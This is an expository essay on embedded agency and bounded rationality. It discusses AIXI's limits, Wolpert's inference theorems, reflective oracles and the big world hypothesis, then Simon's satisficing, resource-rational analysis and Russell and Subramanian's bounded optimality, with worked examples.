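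The objection to AIXI is that it is much bigger than the world it learns about, and that its results depend on this. The fact that nobody can run AIXI is not the problem, because an impractical theory can still explain something about practical agents. If the objection is right, an embedded agent has problems that AIXI never meets, beyond having to calculate less exactly, consider fewer models or describe the world more coarsely.

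One of these concerns how an agent chooses. AIXI's decision rule requires a function from actions to outcomes. Emmy's action is another fact about her world, and she may know herself well enough to predict it. If she is certain that she will not take some action, the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0, which is undefined.

Self-knowledge can also mislead an agent. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that the five yields more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". If $P$ had a proof, a long enough search would find it, and the agent would take the five.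 $P$ would then be true, because the agent would get 5, and the part about the ten holds automatically if the agent doesn't take it. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent's logic can verify this reasoning. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a logic that can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof can also prove the statement itself. Hence $P$ has a proof, and searching longer doesn't help the agent, because a long enough search finds that proof and leads it to take the five.

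Although few people would build a robot this way, the example shows that an agent needs a way to consider actions it will not take, and that accurate knowledge of its own program does not provide one.

### How much of the world fits in memory

A counting argument limits what an embedded agent can know at any one moment. A memory of $n$ bits can be in $2^n$ states. If the world has $N$ bits in total, including the agent's memory, and every combination of them is possible, the world can be in $2^N$ states. Each state of the memory then goes with

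$$\frac{2^N}{2^n}=2^{N-n}$$

states of the world on average, and the agent cannot tell these apart. $N$ exceeds $n$ as soon as anything exists besides the agent's memory, so extra memory never closes the gap. It enlarges the agent and the world by the same amount.

An agent that is part of the world it models cannot hold a complete explicit model, meaning one that stores every bit of the world separately, including the bits of the model itself. A full copy of the agent's memory would fill that memory, leaving no room for the rest of the world.

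An agent could still hold a compressed model of the world, because the argument assumes that every combination of bits is possible, and in an orderly world most are not. If the warehouse lamps from the earlier example all followed a timer, the robot could store the time instead of 20 lamp bits. An agent could also contain a full description of its own design, just as a program can print its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than the world might even know the exact laws of physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

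An agent can also use a partial model. The warehouse with its random lamps has about 419 million states, which take 29 bits to tell apart, but only 400 combinations of position and battery level, which take 9. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* poses the general problem of finding, for a given territory and class of questions, the map that discards as much information as possible while still allowing accurate answers. The counting argument shows that an embedded agent has to discard some information, but not which information.

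### Questions that a device gets wrong

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that no device inside a universe, however much memory it has, can correctly answer every yes-or-no question about that universe.

Let $U$ be the set of possible histories of the universe. Wolpert describes a device by two functions on $U$. The *setup* $X(u)$ covers how the device is configured in history $u$, including the question put to it. The *conclusion* $Y(u)$ is its answer, $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. The description fits a telescope with its astronomer, a computer that forecasts the weather, and a record of the past. The device *infers* a quantity $\Gamma(u)$ if, for each possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ such that in every history with that setup

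$$Y(u)=+1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\Gamma(u)=\gamma.$$

Let $\Gamma=-Y$, which is $+1$ when the device answers no. Inferring $\Gamma$ means correctly answering the question "Will you answer no?" To do so, the device would need a setup in which it answers yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible.

Wolpert shows that the question can look like ordinary physics. Suppose a computer's display can read "yes" or "no" at noon in a deterministic universe. The laws of physics carry all the states in which it reads "yes" forward to a set of states at one o'clock. Before noon, someone asks the computer whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside that set. If distinct states never merge, the correct answer is yes exactly when the display reads "no" at noon. The computer will be wrong even if someone has loaded the right answer into its memory.

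The proof needs few assumptions. The history of the universe has to determine the setup and the answer, the device must be capable of both answers, and success means being correct in every history with the chosen setup. The proof does not rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. In a later review, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) stresses that the limits would hold in a finite classical universe, even for agents computationally more powerful than any Turing machine.

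Guaranteed correctness is a strict demand, though, and a device could be right about nearly everything without contradicting the theorem. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity there is some possible device that infers it, so a different computer might answer a question the first cannot. He acknowledges that the limits often don't matter, because people usually care about particular questions rather than all of them. This seems the right way to read the result. It refutes Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that a sufficiently informed mind could predict the whole future, at least for minds inside the universe, but it hardly affects a robot checking whether a corridor is blocked.

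The problem becomes practical when the world reacts to the agent's predictions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route an unfinished road will take, when the builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong.

### Worlds that contain another AIXI

AIXI is badly equipped for a world that contains agents like itself. Its hypotheses are programs, so it considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable. If two AIXIs play a game against each other, each faces an environment that is not among its hypotheses.

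In game theory, a player's prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to how the other players actually behave. The term comes from a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Without a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent's total logarithmic prediction loss still exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ in its class by at most $-\log w(h)$, where $w(h)$ is the starting weight of $h$. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its probabilities may be badly calibrated.

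Coin flips can produce these swings. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or that it does so 60 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of more than $10^{17}$ to 1 for one of the false hypotheses. With enough further flips, the agent will become just as sure of the other.

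Enlarging the class of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem in any obvious way. If the class includes environments that can consult a halting oracle, it includes the original AIXI. But the ideal agent for this larger class needs a stronger oracle, so it is again missing from its own hypotheses. The same problem recurs at each step up the hierarchy described in the previous section.

*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this regress. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does machine $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $M$ may consult the same oracle. This could lead to a paradox. Suppose $M$ queries the oracle about whether $M$ itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, $M$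 outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and $M$ would never output 1. If $1-q$ were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and $M$ would always output 1. The only consistent value is $q=\tfrac12$, which puts $M$'s probability of outputting 1 exactly at the threshold, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

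Players of rock-paper-scissors escape the same paradox by choosing each move with probability one third. With a reflective oracle, an agent can treat other agents as ordinary parts of the environment, and a Bayesian agent can be one of the things it has hypotheses about. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so the construction is no further from what real computers can do than the Solomonoff prior is. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that its agents still have unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. Reflective oracles let agents model each other consistently, but they don't help a small agent model a much larger world.

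*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) builds a theory of embedded agents on this construction. Like Self-AIXI, these agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis is a whole *universe*, which includes the agent and its environment. The hypothesis class contains all computable universes. Reflective oracles ensure that it also contains universes with several such agents, so the prior has a grain of truth.

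When an agent is part of the world it models, what it learns about itself becomes evidence about other agents. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent, two unrelated agents of this size take about 2,000. An agent and its copy take little more than 1,000, because the second can be specified as a copy of the first. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore favours universes in which agents resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, under their universal prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

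Being part of the world it models can change how an agent behaves in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where it plays against its own copy. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting earns more whatever the copy does, so standard game theory recommends it. But an agent may treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. If $p$ is the probability that the copy makes the same choice, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting $p+5(1-p)$, so cooperating is better whenever $p$ exceeds 5/7.

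Meulemans and colleagues regard this *evidential* reasoning as rational for embedded agents. Causal decision theorists disagree, because choosing to cooperate does not make the copy cooperate. The dispute is over whether an agent should evaluate an action by what it causes or by what it indicates, and a theorem about prediction cannot settle it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never tries, a weakness AIXI already had.

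### The big world hypothesis

Work on reflective oracles assumes agents of unlimited size, but other researchers start by assuming that the agent's size is limited. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent cannot represent the best fixed solution. Such an agent should keep adapting to whatever part of the world it is dealing with. For example, a robot with memory for the map of only one warehouse may do best to relearn the layout every time it moves to another, even if no warehouse ever changes.

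Researchers often impose this situation on an agent by limiting its memory or computation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives it from the agent's place in the world. The paper defines a *universal-local environment* as one that can run any program and in which every part follows the same local rule, so what happens next in one place depends only on a finite neighbourhood.

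One example is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Some starting patterns act as general-purpose computers, so the grid could in principle contain an agent. Predicting one cell a single step ahead requires knowing a 3 by 3 block of cells, two steps requires a 5 by 5 block, and 100 steps requires a 201 by 201 block, or 40,401 cells. A finite agent will therefore run out of memory if it tries to predict far enough ahead in full detail.

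Lewandowski and colleagues represent the agent as an automaton that occupies a finite region of the environment, with some cells for input, some for output and the rest for its internal state. They prove that such an agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states, and that its capacity cannot exceed what its internal region can hold. An agent with $n$ internal cells of two colours has at most $2^n$ internal states, so with constant input it must start repeating itself within $2^n$ steps. There are always behaviours it cannot produce. This result makes the counting argument a theorem about every agent in a class of worlds.

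A limit on capacity does not show that an agent should never stop learning. A thermostat is tiny compared with its world, and a fixed rule serves it well. To get the stronger conclusion, Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent a particular objective, which they call *interactivity*. Let $b$ stand for the agent's inputs and outputs and $K$, as before, for the length of the shortest program. Interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

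$$I_T=K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1}).$$

The first term is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour, and the second is the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple. One that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past does not help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. If the agent's capacity is $C$, its highest possible score lies between $\alpha C$ and $C$, up to constants, for some fraction $\alpha$ below 1. More capacity therefore always allows a higher score.

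$K$ is incomputable, so the experiments replace it with prediction error. A predictor, which is always linear, forecasts the agent's future behaviour. The agent's score is the squared errors of a frozen copy of the predictor minus those of a copy that keeps learning. The test has no outside world, and the agent sees only its own last action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network turns this list into the next action. At every step, the program simulates 10 future actions and adjusts the network to increase the score.

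Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of network with up to four layers. Networks with the usual nonlinear units (ReLUs) could not sustain interactivity, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Deep linear networks did sustain it, with actions that rose and fell in a slowly changing wave. Extra width raised their score slightly and extra depth raised it a lot. A deep linear network can represent only the functions that a single linear layer can, but depth changes how it learns.

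The result doesn't show that linear networks are better at continual learning in general. To adjust the network, the program has to trace effects through 10 simulated steps of up to four layers each, which is like adjusting a network up to 40 layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues say the instability this causes may explain part of the difference. The linear predictor may also favour a linear policy because that policy's actions are easier for it to learn.

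Interactivity seems useful as a test of continual learning but doubtful as a goal. A device that plays the same random 1,000-bit recording over and over scores nearly 1,000, close to the maximum for its memory, without learning anything. It scores this high because its next 1,000 bits take a program of about 1,000 bits to produce without the past, but only a short copy instruction with it. The proof that it is suboptimal to stop learning does not exclude this case, because it counts any change of internal state as learning, even the movement of a playback counter. The version with prediction errors does exclude it, because a predictor that has mastered the recording gains nothing from further learning. But under that version, an agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by definition, whatever the world is like.

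The objective also doesn't include reward, so a delivery robot that had found the best route would have to give it up for more elaborate behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest using interactivity as an additional reward for exploration, and speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn any less demanding behaviour, including what its task requires. They have not tested this, and the device with the recording counts against it.

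### Storing information in the surroundings

An agent can do more than its internal memory alone would allow, because it can also write things down. A Turing machine is a finite controller with an unlimited tape, and without the tape it is a finite automaton. An embedded agent can use part of its world as a tape. The counting argument still applies at each moment, since the agent can act only on what is in its memory and in front of its sensors. But over time it can draw on far more than it could hold at once.

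Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formally define this idea in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. An *artifact* is an observation that guarantees that the agent made some other particular observation earlier. For example, if a reader folds a page only when she stops reading, she can infer from a folded page that she has seen that page unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can omit at least one observation without losing any information about the next observation, because the artifact already determines the omitted one.

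Martin and colleagues tested the idea on agents that learn to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. Faint noise patterns distinguish the cells, and each visit to the goal earns a reward of 1. The simplest agents estimate the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels they see. The researchers varied the number of weights, by cropping the image, and what was drawn on the floor. The table shows the average total reward over 30 runs.

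| Weights per action | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path marked on the floor, an agent with 16 weights earned more than three times as much reward as one with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the environment can serve as part of the agent's memory, even though nothing in the reward encourages the agent to use it that way.

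The evidence is strongest for the paths that least resemble memory. The experimenters drew the shortest path, so it works more like a signpost than a record of what the agent did. The random path is also unrelated to the agent's past, yet it helped more than the agent's own trail at every size except the smallest. Perhaps the marks help mainly by making places easier to tell apart.

The agent's own trail is the clearest case of external memory, and its gains are modest. In Martin and colleagues' experiments, the trail raised the average total of agents with 256 weights by 757, with standard errors of 284 and 452 on the two averages, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. They count it as a success that agents with 256 weights and a trail beat agents with 400 weights and no trail, by 7,599 to 6,434, but agents with 256 weights also did better than those with 400 when neither had a trail.

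## What is bounded rationality?

An agent smaller than its world provably has to choose with a partial model and an unfinished calculation, but the proofs don't show how it should choose. The American social scientist Herbert Simon began to answer this question in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power that people and other organisms actually have. His term for it, *bounded rationality*, now covers several theories, which disagree about what a limited agent should aim at and why simple rules so often work.

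### Economic man

Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that he first met the problem in a mid-1930s study of Milwaukee's playgrounds. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together and agreed on their purpose, but they quarrelled constantly over how to divide money between upkeep and supervising play. The textbook economic answer was to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. The managers could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar achieved in either use. They also pictured the playgrounds differently, one as a green space in a grey city and the other as a place where adults help children play.

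The textbook account of rational choice assumes an "economic man", who knows the relevant facts about his environment, has stable preferences, and can calculate which of his options serves them best. If $V(s)$ is the payoff of an outcome $s$, he picks the action with the highest expected $V(s)$, as AIXI does. Simon objected that this requires the chooser to foresee every outcome, rank all of them on a single scale and give each a probability. He found no evidence that people do this in choices that are at all complex, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at it than anyone suspects.

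### Good enough instead of best

Simon's main simplification was to let the payoff $V(s)$ take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for any other. The line between them is the *aspiration level*, a term he took from psychology. Someone selling a house, for example, might count any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. The chooser picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, looks for an action whose possible outcomes all fall within that set, and takes the first one found. Simon soon named this *satisficing*.

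Chess shows how much work this can save. Eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations. When Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The player only has to recognise clearly won positions, not rank all the others. Two positions are a small sample, and the saving depends on enough of the won positions in chess being easy to recognise.

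Satisficing also helps when goals have no common measure. A job seeker can check whether the salary, the climate and the work each reach an acceptable level, $V_i(s)\ge k_i$ for every goal $i$. To maximise, the job seeker would have to put all three on one scale, for example by deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

There may be no satisfactory action, or there may be several. The 1955 paper addresses this by letting the aspiration level rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not. Alternatively, the chooser can persist, keeping its standard and looking for options it had not considered.

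Whether a simple rule is adequate depends on the surroundings as much as on the agent. A companion paper from 1956 describes an imaginary creature that needs only food. It wanders at random, and walks to food when it sees some. Suppose that food lies at one place in 10,000, that each step brings 1,000 new places into view, and that the creature can take 100 steps before it must have spotted a meal. It then starves with probability

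$$\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{100{,}000}\approx 0.000045,$$

or about one chance in 22,000 per meal. It has no map and calculates no probabilities. If food were a hundred times scarcer, the same creature would starve nine times out of ten.

### Simplified worlds and rational procedures

According to Simon's lecture, a designer who cannot compute the best action in the real world can either find the optimum for a simplified world or find a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

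His own work on factory production took the first route. In a one-period version of the problem, a manager has to decide how much to produce, $x$, before knowing the demand $D$. If the cost of missing the demand is $(x-D)^2$, the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-D)^2\big]=\big(x-\mathbb{E}[D]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(D).$$

The variance of demand does not depend on $x$, so the manager needs only the average. Using the average is optimal if a shortage costs as much as an equal surplus, but at best satisfactory if shortages cost more. The warehouse robot can likewise either plan perfectly over its 400 combinations of position and battery level, or look for an acceptable route using a description that also includes people and spillages.

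Bounded rationality shifts attention from the decision to the method of reaching it. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon calls behaviour *substantively* rational if it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, however the agent arrived at it. Behaviour is *procedurally* rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. For example, which diet meets a list of nutritional limits most cheaply is a question of substantive rationality, with one right answer. How to find that diet, and how much computing the method takes, are questions of procedural rationality.

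For some problems, he argued, only the procedural question is worth asking. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are about $6\times10^{16}$ routes, so a theory on which the shortest route is the best choice is useless without a practical way to find it. Mathematicians have since found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of stops, using better procedures that avoid checking every route. This tends to support his view that procedures are what to study.

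### Is satisficing just optimisation with search costs?

Economists replied that examining options uses resources, so a sensible maximiser stops at some point, and to an outside observer this looks the same as having an aspiration level. George Stigler worked out a theory of search along these lines in 1961, using the example of buying a second-hand car.

A small search problem makes it possible to check the reply. An agent receives offers one at a time. Each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, costs 0.02 to inspect, and disappears if the agent turns it down. Suppose the agent accepts any offer above a threshold $r$. If it already had an offer of exactly $r$, one more inspection would improve on it by

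$$\int_r^1(x-r)\,dx=\frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

on average. The best threshold is where this gain equals the cost of 0.02, so $(1-r)^2=0.04$ and $r=0.8$. One offer in five is above 0.8, so the agent expects to inspect five offers and pay 0.10. The offer it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.80.

So far the economists are right. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.8 and an agent that optimises with search costs do exactly the same thing. Nor does the level have to be exact. With any threshold $t$ below 1, the expected result is

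$$\frac{1+t}{2}-\frac{0.02}{1-t},$$

which is at least 0.75 for every threshold between 0.6 and 0.9.

The calculation used the distribution of the offers, however, which a searcher often doesn't know. The appendix to the 1955 paper solves a similar problem for the house seller. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and then setting the best prices on later days. Simon notes that the seller needs virtually complete information about future offers to work that out. A seller without it will start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

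Suppose that the offers actually lie between 0 and 0.5. The best threshold is then about 0.36. An agent that keeps to 0.8 will never accept anything and will pay 0.02 forever. Compare an agent that also starts at 0.8 but lowers its aspiration by 0.05 after every refusal:

| Rule | Offers from 0 to 1 | Offers from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.8 | 0.80 | Never stops |
| Fixed threshold of 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
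| Start at 0.8, lower by 0.05 after each refusal | 0.77 | 0.20 |

The falling aspiration is never the best rule in the table, but it scores only 0.03 below the best in the richer world and still ends with a gain in the poorer one.

A defender of optimisation can answer that the agent should have assigned a probability to each possible distribution and learned from the offers. Such an agent would do better, on average over those possibilities, than one with a falling aspiration. It would also need a prior over distributions and a much longer calculation, and it could still do badly if the true distribution was one it had left out. One can therefore describe satisficing as optimal search under suitable assumptions, but this doesn't explain how an agent without those assumptions could find its threshold. Simon conceded that adjustable aspirations might lead to the optimal choice in the long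 run, but he valued the adjustment because an agent can actually carry it out.

### Type II rationality and its regress

Deliberation, like search, uses resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the British mathematician I. J. Good took maximising expected utility to be the ordinary principle of rationality, and observed in 1952 that following it takes time and effort, which real agents have reason to save. He later gave the name *type II rationality* to maximising expected utility with the time and effort of deliberation taken into account.

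In the search problem, the exact threshold is worth 0.80 and the cruder falling aspiration rule is worth 0.77. If learning the distribution and calculating the threshold would reduce the payoff by more than 0.03, about as much as one and a half inspections, then the falling aspiration rule is the type II rational choice.

But to make that comparison, the agent would need the figure of 0.80, which comes from the calculation it is deciding whether to do. It could estimate the benefit of calculating, but the estimate also takes effort, and so does deciding how much effort to put into the estimate, which leads to a regress. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, suspected that any theory that accounts for the effort of thinking would end in paradox, though he could not prove it.

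The regress is fatal only if the agent itself has to justify every level of its reasoning. Simon accepted a hierarchy in which one rule sets the aspiration level, another may adjust that rule, and theorists make clear which level they are discussing. At some level the agent follows a rule without justifying it, which stops the regress but doesn't explain what makes that rule good. A designer can answer that by comparing whole programs before the agent runs, which is the idea behind bounded optimality.

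### When simple rules predict better

In Good's theory, a simple rule is a concession to the time and effort that computation takes, and an agent without those limits would do better to use the full calculation. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues claim that a simple rule can be *more* accurate than a complex one, even when thinking takes no time or effort. They judge a rule by its *ecological rationality*, or how well it fits the structure of the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two kinds of bird, one that picks insects off plants and one that catches them in flight. The first has the better method where most of the insects sit on leaves, but neither method is better everywhere.

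An early example is a crude formula that the psychologist Robyn Dawes used in 1979 to predict whether couples would call their marriages happy. He subtracted how often they argued from how often they made love. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. Dawes claimed only that such formulas predict almost as well as statistically fitted ones and take much less effort. Gigerenzer's group later found that counting the cues for and against an outcome predicted new cases better than linear regression did when the regression was fitted to only a few cases.

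The explanation is the trade-off between bias and variance. On new cases, a prediction method's expected squared error has three parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}.$$

Bias is how far off the method's predictions are on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

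For example, suppose an outcome equals 1.2 times one cue plus 0.8 times another, plus noise. The cues and the noise are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. A simple rule adds the two cues, as if both weights were 1. Each weight is off by 0.2, which adds $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$ to the squared error however much data there is. The rule has no variance because its weights are fixed. Linear regression estimates the weights from $n$ past cases. It has no bias, but its estimates vary with the sample, which adds $2/(n-3)$ to the squared error on average. This is 0.20 with 13 cases, 0.08 with 28, and 0.02 with 103. The simple rule therefore predicts better on average when there are fewer than 28 cases, and regression does when there are more.

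The rule does well here because the true weights are nearly equal. If they were 2 and 0, summing the cues would add 2 to the error instead of 0.08, and regression would predict better with as few as five cases. A 2016 comparison by Jan Malte Lichtenberg and Özgür Şimşek found the same pattern in real data. At least one simple model predicted well on almost every data set, but none did so on all of them. An agent therefore benefits only if it can tell which rule suits its surroundings. The crude formulas also depend on prior knowledge. Dawes stressed that a person has to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

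An agent can do better by using limited information cautiously than by ignoring it. With 28 cases, where the simple rule and regression tie at 0.08, the agent can set each weight halfway between 1 and the regression's estimate. This halves the simple rule's distance to the truth and quarters the regression's variance, for a total of $0.02+0.02=0.04$. An ideal Bayesian agent makes adjustments of this kind automatically if its prior makes similar weights likely. The simple rule's success against a method that relies too heavily on a small sample is a good reason to be wary of flexible models, but it doesn't show that a limited agent can outdo the ideal one.

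### Resource-rational analysis

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths returned to the cost of computation in 2020 with *resource-rational analysis*, a method for explaining how the mind works. The researcher states what problem a mental process solves, then makes assumptions about which operations the mind can perform and what they cost, and derives the best procedure $h$ from the available set $\mathcal{H}$:

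$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result of }h)-\text{cost}(h)\big].$$

The researcher then compares the procedure with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they don't match.

One success is the explanation of *anchoring*, the tendency of people who start an estimate from a given number (the anchor) to end up too close to it. Suppose the anchor is off by 16, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and the effort of making an adjustment is as undesirable as 1.5 units of error. The first three adjustments reduce the error to 8, 4 and 2. A fourth would remove only one unit, which isn't worth the effort, so the best procedure stops with an error of 2. The answer is biased towards the anchor, but the person has done nothing wrong given the effort that thinking takes.

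In the same example, a cost of 3 per adjustment gives a predicted error of 4, and a cost of 0.6 gives an error of 1, so a researcher who sees the error first can explain it by choosing a cost to match. The claim that people optimise under constraints then rules out very little, unless the researcher measures the cost independently or uses the same cost to predict behaviour in another task. Simon had a related complaint about the evidence for maximising. Demand for a good usually falls when its price rises, and economists took this as support for their theory of the rational consumer. But Gary Becker, who was no critic of that theory, had shown that many irrational rules predict the same fall, because people can buy less at a higher price.

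Some biases are hard to explain by limited resources. In one experiment that Simon describes, people try to predict a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the symbols are X and the rest 0. Always guessing X is right 70 per cent of the time. Most people instead guess X about 70 per cent of the time, and are right in only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58$ per cent of cases. They can hardly be saving effort, because always giving the same answer is easier. They seem to be looking for a pattern, which may be a useful habit where patterns are common.

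Other people's judgements move in the opposite direction to the evidence. Daniel Batson reported in 1975 that some Christians who believed a fake article about evidence against the divinity of Jesus ended up with stronger faith. In the *size-weight illusion*, which psychologists have replicated many times, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. In a 2019 version by Isabel Won and colleagues, people lifted a 250-gram box, and then the same box together with two 30-gram boxes. They reported that the single box felt heavier than all three together. A shortage of time or memory could explain why people underweight evidence, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would go against it.

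Lieder and Griffiths reply that they offer a method for studying the mind and do not claim that the mind is optimal. They add that the mind does not have to choose its computations perfectly, since it can use a good heuristic for that too. This avoids the regress by leaving most of the optimising to evolution and learning. Those also have limits, because a learner never knows the statistics of its environment for certain, and the environment may change before it has adapted.

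### Which theory does a designer need?

Much of the disagreement about bounded rationality comes from using one name for three kinds of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates *descriptive* theories, which explain how people actually decide, from *normative* theories, which set the standard for judging decisions, and *prescriptive* theories, which recommend how an agent with particular abilities should decide. The same distinctions apply to arithmetic. Peano's axioms are normative because they determine which sums are right, but they don't describe how children add, and they aren't a practical way to teach addition.

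Evidence about human biases counts against resource rationality as a description of people, but it has no bearing on whether a robot should take into account the resources its computing uses. Similarly, the fact that people satisfice does not show that a machine should.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's limits should also change the normative standard, such as the requirement that its beliefs be consistent. Christopher Cherniak pointed out in 1986 that checking as few as 140 independent beliefs for consistency could mean going through about $1.4\times10^{42}$ cases. (This is $2^{140}$, the number of ways to label each belief true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, which recounts the example, calls the cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.) One response is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so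 consistency cannot be the standard. Another is that consistency remains the ideal, and limited agents should come as close to it as they can.

The second response is risky advice for a designer, because a procedure can behave more like the ideal agent and still do worse. In the search problem, the ideal threshold is 0.8. A threshold of 0.95 is closer to the ideal than one of 0.6, but it earns about 0.58, while the threshold of 0.6 earns 0.75. It seems better to keep expected reward as the normative standard, count the resources used in computing against it, and judge each procedure by how much it earns on the machine that will run it. The designer then needs a prescriptive theory, which recommends a procedure for a given machine and range of environments. Human heuristics are useful as candidates to test. Simon hoped that his definitions might suggest ways to design computers as well as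 explain people.

Existing software gives designers little help in managing the resources an agent uses. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) compares AI agents with the *process*, the unit in which an operating system runs a program. The operating system can limit a process's memory and time, but it has no information about what the process is for or whether letting it continue is worthwhile. Foster lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed agents. The searcher that holds out for 0.8 in the poorer world fails in this way. A time limit would eventually stop it without an accepted offer, whereas a falling aspiration would have made it accept one.

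## What does it mean for a limited agent to be optimal?

If a designer judges procedures by how well they perform on the machine that will run them, the natural goal is the procedure that performs best. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) formally defined this goal and called it *bounded optimality*. The paper compared it with three older standards of rationality and argued that it is the only one of the four that a real agent can meet.

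### Four standards of rationality

Timed chess shows how the four standards differ. A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. It would find the best move instantly, even with one second left. AIXI meets this standard under Solomonoff's prior, but only if we assume its calculations take no time.

A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started computing. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game is calculatively rational, but according to Russell and Subramanian it may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it would lose on time before making its first move.

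A *metalevel rational* agent also optimises its thinking. For each decision, it carries out the computations that lead to the best result after accounting for the time they take. This is one reading of Good's type II rationality. But finding the best computations also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem.

A *bounded-optimal* agent runs a program that does at least as well as any other program its machine can run. Let $M$ be the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the finite set of programs that fit on it, and $p(E)$ the probability of each environment $E$. Let $V(l,M,E)$ be the utility that program $l$ earns when $M$ runs it in $E$, where the world keeps moving while the program computes. The bounded-optimal program is

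$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}\sum_{E}p(E)\,V(l,M,E).$$

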